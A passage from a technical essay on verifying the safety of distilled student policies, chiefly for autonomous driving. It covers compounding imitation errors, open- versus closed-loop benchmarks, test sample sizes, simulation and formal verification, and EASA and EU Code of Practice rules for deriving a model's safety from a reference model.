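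The first premise also depends on how the teacher was tested. If developers tested it with a shield running, or with exact positions from a simulator, they showed only that the teacher was safe with that help, which the student may not have.

### How small errors compound

The limit above treats each drive as a pass or a fail. If every moment in the wrong lane adds to the danger, Ross and colleagues' earlier result applies, and the possible harm grows with the square of the drive's length.

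Take the same 600-decision drive and a student that never gets back on course after its first mistake. By decision $t$, the chance that it has left the teacher's path is at most $t\epsilon$. Adding these chances over the whole drive gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} t\,\epsilon \;\approx\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\epsilon\,T^2 = 180.$$

If mistakes occur independently, a student that never recovers from a mistake spends an average of 149 decisions off course, a quarter of a 600-decision drive. A student that recovers immediately from every mistake spends an average of 0.6 decisions off course. Both students agree with the teacher on 99.9% of decisions in the teacher's own drives.

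*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) gives the standard bound in a form that covers both cases:

$$J(\pi_T) - J(\hat{\pi}) \;\lesssim\; R\,T\,L.$$

Here $J$ is the expected total reward, which we now want to maximise, for the teacher $\pi_T$ and the student $\hat{\pi}$. $R$ is the most reward a drive can earn, $L$ is the student's error on the teacher's data, and $\lesssim$ means "at most, up to a constant factor". The possible loss grows in proportion to $T$ if a drive earns a single point for arriving safely ($R = 1$), and in proportion to $T^2$ if every good decision earns a point ($R = T$). Ross and Bagnell showed in 2010 that a problem with three states can reach this limit, so no bound that holds for every problem can be much lower.

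*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that on some tasks, any algorithm that learns only from recordings compounds its errors. If the teacher always takes the same action in the same state, the loss is guaranteed to be at most about $|S|\,T^2/N$, where $|S|$ is the number of possible states, $T$ is the length of a drive, and $N$ is the number of recorded drives. Keeping the same guarantee for drives twice as long therefore takes four times as many recordings.

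Errors can be even worse for steering and braking, because these actions vary continuously. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that in some unstable systems, the error can grow exponentially with the number of steps even when the training error is small. A deviation of 1 millimetre that grows by 10% at each step reaches almost 14 metres after 100 steps. Longer recordings do not help in these cases.

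These are worst cases, and a car that steers back towards the middle of its lane after each error may never drift far. Developers have to let a student drive to find out whether it corrects its errors this way.

### Agreement on recordings and driving alone

*Open-loop* tests give the policy recorded situations, so its answers don't affect what it receives next. In *closed-loop* tests, its actions determine the next situation. Open-loop tests need few resources and are repeatable, but they cannot measure accumulating errors, interaction with other road users or recovery from mistakes, as the survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out.

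*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collects published results for driving systems tested both open-loop and closed-loop. The closed-loop test was Bench2Drive, which has 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator. Among seven systems, the one whose planned path stayed closest to the expert's had the second-lowest driving score. The paper reports a rank correlation of -0.36, where -1 would mean that systems with paths closer to the expert's always scored higher. Recalculating the correlation from the seven pairs of figures in the paper's table gives only -0.14. With so few systems, neither number is reliably different from zero.

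A newer open-loop score did much better, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across eight systems. It checks whether each planned path would cause a collision, leave the road or make too little progress. The collision part alone reached only 0.45. All eight systems scored between 97.8% and 99.5% on that part, too close together for the low correlation to show that collisions are unimportant. Bench2Drive's driving score also penalises slowness. The system with the best collision score came fifth of the eight, which the researchers attribute to its caution. A developer concerned with safety should therefore count closed-loop collisions separately from the combined score.

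*DriveE2E* (2025) found a similar reversal in simulated traffic based on real roads. Of the systems tested, VAD had the smallest average error on recordings, at 0.89 metres, but UniAD drove best, with a 47% success rate. The system with the largest error on recordings also drove worst, so an open-loop test can still identify a very poor student.

Such reversals also have causes other than compounding. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that open-loop tests often penalise a valid alternative, such as passing an obstacle on the other side, and that closed-loop results also depend on the simulator and the controller that turns a planned path into steering.

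Some benchmarks fall between the two. The second version of NAVSIM, which supplied the newer score's basic method, adds camera views rendered in advance near the human driver's path. But *LaWanle* (2026) points out that the model still never receives a view produced by its own plan. Other benchmarks rebuild real drives as three-dimensional scenes and render what the car would see from its current position.

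### A test procedure

The following procedure draws on the methods and failures in the earlier cases.

1. Freeze the version that people will use, including any compression, the final hardware and, for a language model, the prompt format. Any later change creates a new version.
2. Run it alone in closed loop, with only the inputs it will have in use. For a language model, this means letting it write whole answers and use its tools without any instruction that was present only in training.
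3. Run the same scenarios with the training component switched back on. The difference measures how much the policy depends on it, as it did in the snake games.
4. Sort the failures by whether the teacher relied on something the student could not observe.
5. Search deliberately for rare failures.
6. In early use, run the teacher silently alongside the student and have people review serious disagreements.
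7. Repeat the tests after each retraining or compression.

The third step suits teachers and shields. Switching a critic or grader back on would change nothing, so developers can instead check whether it gives high scores to drives or answers that fail on an independent measure.

For the fourth step, developers can replay each failure in a simulator with the teacher in control. They can then change the hidden fact without changing the student's observation, for example by removing the pedestrian from behind the van. If the teacher's action changes, the teacher was using information the student lacked.

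| Result of the replay | Likely cause | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher fails too | An unavoidable accident, or a fault the student may have copied | Correct the teacher, if another driver could have avoided the accident |
| The teacher succeeds by using a hidden fact | Missing information | More cautious behaviour, another sensor or a runtime guard |
| The teacher succeeds using only what the student could observe | Too little capacity or training | A larger student, or more practice in such scenes |
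| The teacher succeeds only if it takes over much earlier | Compounding error | Training on the student's own driving |

One failure can have several causes, but the sorting stops developers from spending months enlarging a student that needed another sensor.

In the fifth step, testers create hazards far more often than they occur in traffic. Suppose a hazard appears on 1 pass in 10,000. Testers create it in 10,000 simulated passes, and the student fails in 300 of them, or 3%. This hazard then adds $0.03 \times 1/10{,}000$, or three failures per million ordinary passes. In ordinary driving, testers would need about 330,000 passes to expect one such failure. The calculation is accurate only if the estimate of how often the hazard occurs is accurate, and it leaves out any hazard the testers didn't think to create.

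The silent teacher in the sixth step can process recordings in a data centre. This reveals situations missing from the earlier tests, but it cannot reveal mistakes that the teacher and student share, or show what would have happened if the teacher had been driving.

### How many tests are enough

If a policy fails with probability $p$ in each independent trial, the chance of $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

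$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Showing that a car fails less than once in 10 million miles therefore takes about 30 million miles without a failure. With one failure, the total rises to about 47 million miles, and with two, to 63 million. A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week would need seven and a half weeks to cover 30 million miles. If its developers released new software every month, each version would be replaced before it had driven that far.

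Deaths are rarer still. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report, Kalra and Paddock (2016) estimated that demonstrating reliability by driving alone would require hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions, which would take the fleets of the time tens or even hundreds of years. They concluded that developers would need new ways to test autonomous cars. Waymo has since passed 200 million miles, so the lower end is now within reach, though those miles cover many software versions.

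Even a long record without failures may contain little evidence about a particular hazard. If a closed lane appears once in 100,000 miles, a policy meets about 300 of them in 30 million miles. If it handles them all without failure, the upper limit on its failure rate at closed lanes is still 1%, which is far less reassuring than the overall limit of one failure in 10 million miles.

When failures are common, a confidence interval gives the range of success rates that fit the result. The 95% interval is roughly 81% to 94% for 89 successes in 100 trials, as in the highway study, and 84% to 95% for 91 successes. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 89% and 91% would require about 3,500 trials of each policy.

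Developers can often use fewer trials if they test both versions on identical scenarios and count only those where the outcomes differ. For example, removing a shield might change ten outcomes, all for the worse. Chance alone would make all ten change in the same direction in about one in 500 comparisons.

All these figures are valid only if the trials are independent and resemble actual use. Running one scenario 1,000 times provides much less information than running 1,000 different ones. Choosing the best of many policies also inflates its measured success rate. If 20 policies each fail 1% of the time and each takes 100 tests, about seven will get a perfect score by luck, so the chosen policy needs fresh tests.

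### What simulation adds

A simulator can test a policy over millions of miles and in dangerous situations without hurting anyone. It can also repeat a scenario exactly, which the replays above require. But developers have to assume that the simulated world resembles the real one in every way that affects the result.

According to *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025), a developer would have to justify the claim that the simulator reproduces how the real world behaves, covers the conditions the policy will meet, and gives the policy the same kind of inputs it will have in use. The last requirement matters especially here because a simulator built to train an informed teacher contains many facts that the student must not receive by accident.

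Imrie and colleagues give the example of a wheeled delivery robot that has to reach its destination on at least 60% of missions and spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones. One step in such a zone does little harm, so testers have to examine whole missions to identify a violation, rather than judge actions one at a time. They also want a separate team to plan the final tests, which would help if the developers overlooked the same hazards in both training and their own tests.

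Measurements can lose their meaning when researchers move them into a simulator. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) examines the comfort score in Bench2Drive, whose thresholds came from expert driving recorded ten times a second. Earlier researchers had not checked whether the score still measured comfort in a closed-loop test. A car that hardly moves will also brake very gently, so a good comfort score is not evidence that it can drive.

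The size of the test also matters. A perfect result on 220 independent routes would put an upper limit of about 1.4% on the failure rate per route. That limit would not apply directly to ordinary driving, because Bench2Drive builds each route around one difficult event.

### What formal verification adds

Formal verification can prove that a network's output stays within limits for every input in a defined set, not just for the inputs sampled in testing. For one image of a pedestrian, for example, a proof might show that the car brakes even if every pixel changes by up to 1%, a range with too many variations to test one by one.

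The proof does not extend to a different image of a pedestrian. In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency called these methods promising but "limited to local evaluations". It also suggested using them to search for inputs that make the policy violate a requirement, which developers could add to the training data. They would then need new inputs for the final test, since the policy would have trained on the old ones.

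A proof about the student's response to an image also cannot cover a pedestrian who is not in the image. Developers can instead try to prove that the student follows a rule about things it does observe, such as never passing a parked van above a certain speed. This is easier if the student receives a list of objects rather than raw pixels, because the proof needs a mathematical definition of "parked van". But if the system that produces the list misses the van, the rule does not apply.

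### Aviation rules

EASA's March 2024 concept paper on machine learning separates the *trained model*, the result of the learning process, from the *inference model*, the version that runs on the aircraft's computer. EASA expects the applicant to verify both:

1. The applicant tests the trained model, including its response to small disturbances and adverse conditions.
2. The applicant converts it for the target computer and checks every change for its effect on behaviour. A change that affects behaviour goes back to the learning stage for verification.
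3. The applicant tests the inference model's performance, stability and robustness again.
4. The applicant tests it on the target computer and with the sensors and other systems it will work with.

EASA lets developers delete parts of a network that are used only in training. A critic would seem to qualify, but a shield would not, because removing it changes how the system behaves. Distillation produces a new model with new weights, so by the same logic the student needs the full set of tests for a trained model, even if its teacher has already passed them.

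This paper is non-binding guidance for future applications. It covers systems that assist people or work with them under supervision. In June 2026, EASA (2026) proposed a third edition that adds reinforcement learning and systems that may operate with no person present, and took comments on it until 12 August. EASA has separately proposed detailed specifications in response to the EU's AI Act. An industry standard for machine learning in aviation, ED-324/ARP6983, was due at the end of 2026, according to slides from ELISA (2026), a Linux Foundation project on safety-critical software.

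### Rules for development tools

Safety rules have long covered software that engineers use to build or check a product but do not install in it. *Tool qualification* means showing that such software is reliable enough for its job. A teacher could count as such a tool, although the rules were not written with teachers in mind.

In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) proposed a test for AI-based tools. A tool may not need qualification if people fully and independently verify its output, but if they rely on the output without such a check, the tool needs qualification to a standard that matches the risk. Applied to distillation, this would mean that a teacher that only supplies training examples may not need qualification, provided the developer tests the finished student independently. A teacher whose agreement with the student is used as evidence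 of safety would need it, as would a critic that decides whether a new version passes.

The rules for cars follow similar reasoning. Under ISO 26262, the main standard for electronic safety in road vehicles, developers consider whether a faulty tool could introduce an error or fail to detect one, and how likely they would be to notice. ISO has since published ISO/PAS 8800:2024, which covers AI in road vehicles. The ELISA slides list a draft standard, ISO 22440, with an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools.

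### The EU code and models related to a safe one

The EU has a rule for language models that comes close to the inheritance argument. It is in the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act. The chapter covers large-scale risks such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. According to the European Commission, it is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models, which means many small student models fall outside it.

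A company can treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model if it meets three conditions:

- The company foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm in question.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences.
- The company knows of no difference, including in the model's tendencies and safeguards, that it could reasonably expect to increase the risk materially.

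The company must allow a margin for uncertainty and explain its reasoning to the EU's AI Office. In exchange, it need not have outside evaluators test the model before release or give them free access afterwards. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, uses Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models as an example. A company that trained all three together could show that Opus was safe and apply similar safeguards to the smaller ones.

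This makes sense for risks that come from ability. If a large model can't help someone build a weapon, a student that knows less probably can't either. The argument is weaker when the reference model has the dangerous knowledge but refuses to share it. A distilled student could score lower on every knowledge test and still know enough to be dangerous, and it could also refuse less often, as several students in the distillation experiments did. The third condition should exclude such a student, but a company may not know of any difference if it neither tests the student's refusals nor takes the published evidence as a warning.

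The reference model may also have had less scrutiny than its name suggests, because a model that was on the market before the chapter appeared in July 2025 can qualify without completing the code's full assessment. Whether or not the model completed that assessment, the company must understand it well and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable.

Other parts of the code, by Samwald and colleagues, are closer to the test procedure above. They require companies to test how well their safeguards work, including when someone tries to disable them, and to test each model with tools and software that match those it will have in use. For models without the exemption, outside evaluators must also have access to the version with the fewest safeguards. If a company deliberately changes a model in a way that seriously undermines its earlier safety case, for instance through further training,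 the company must complete a new assessment before releasing the change.
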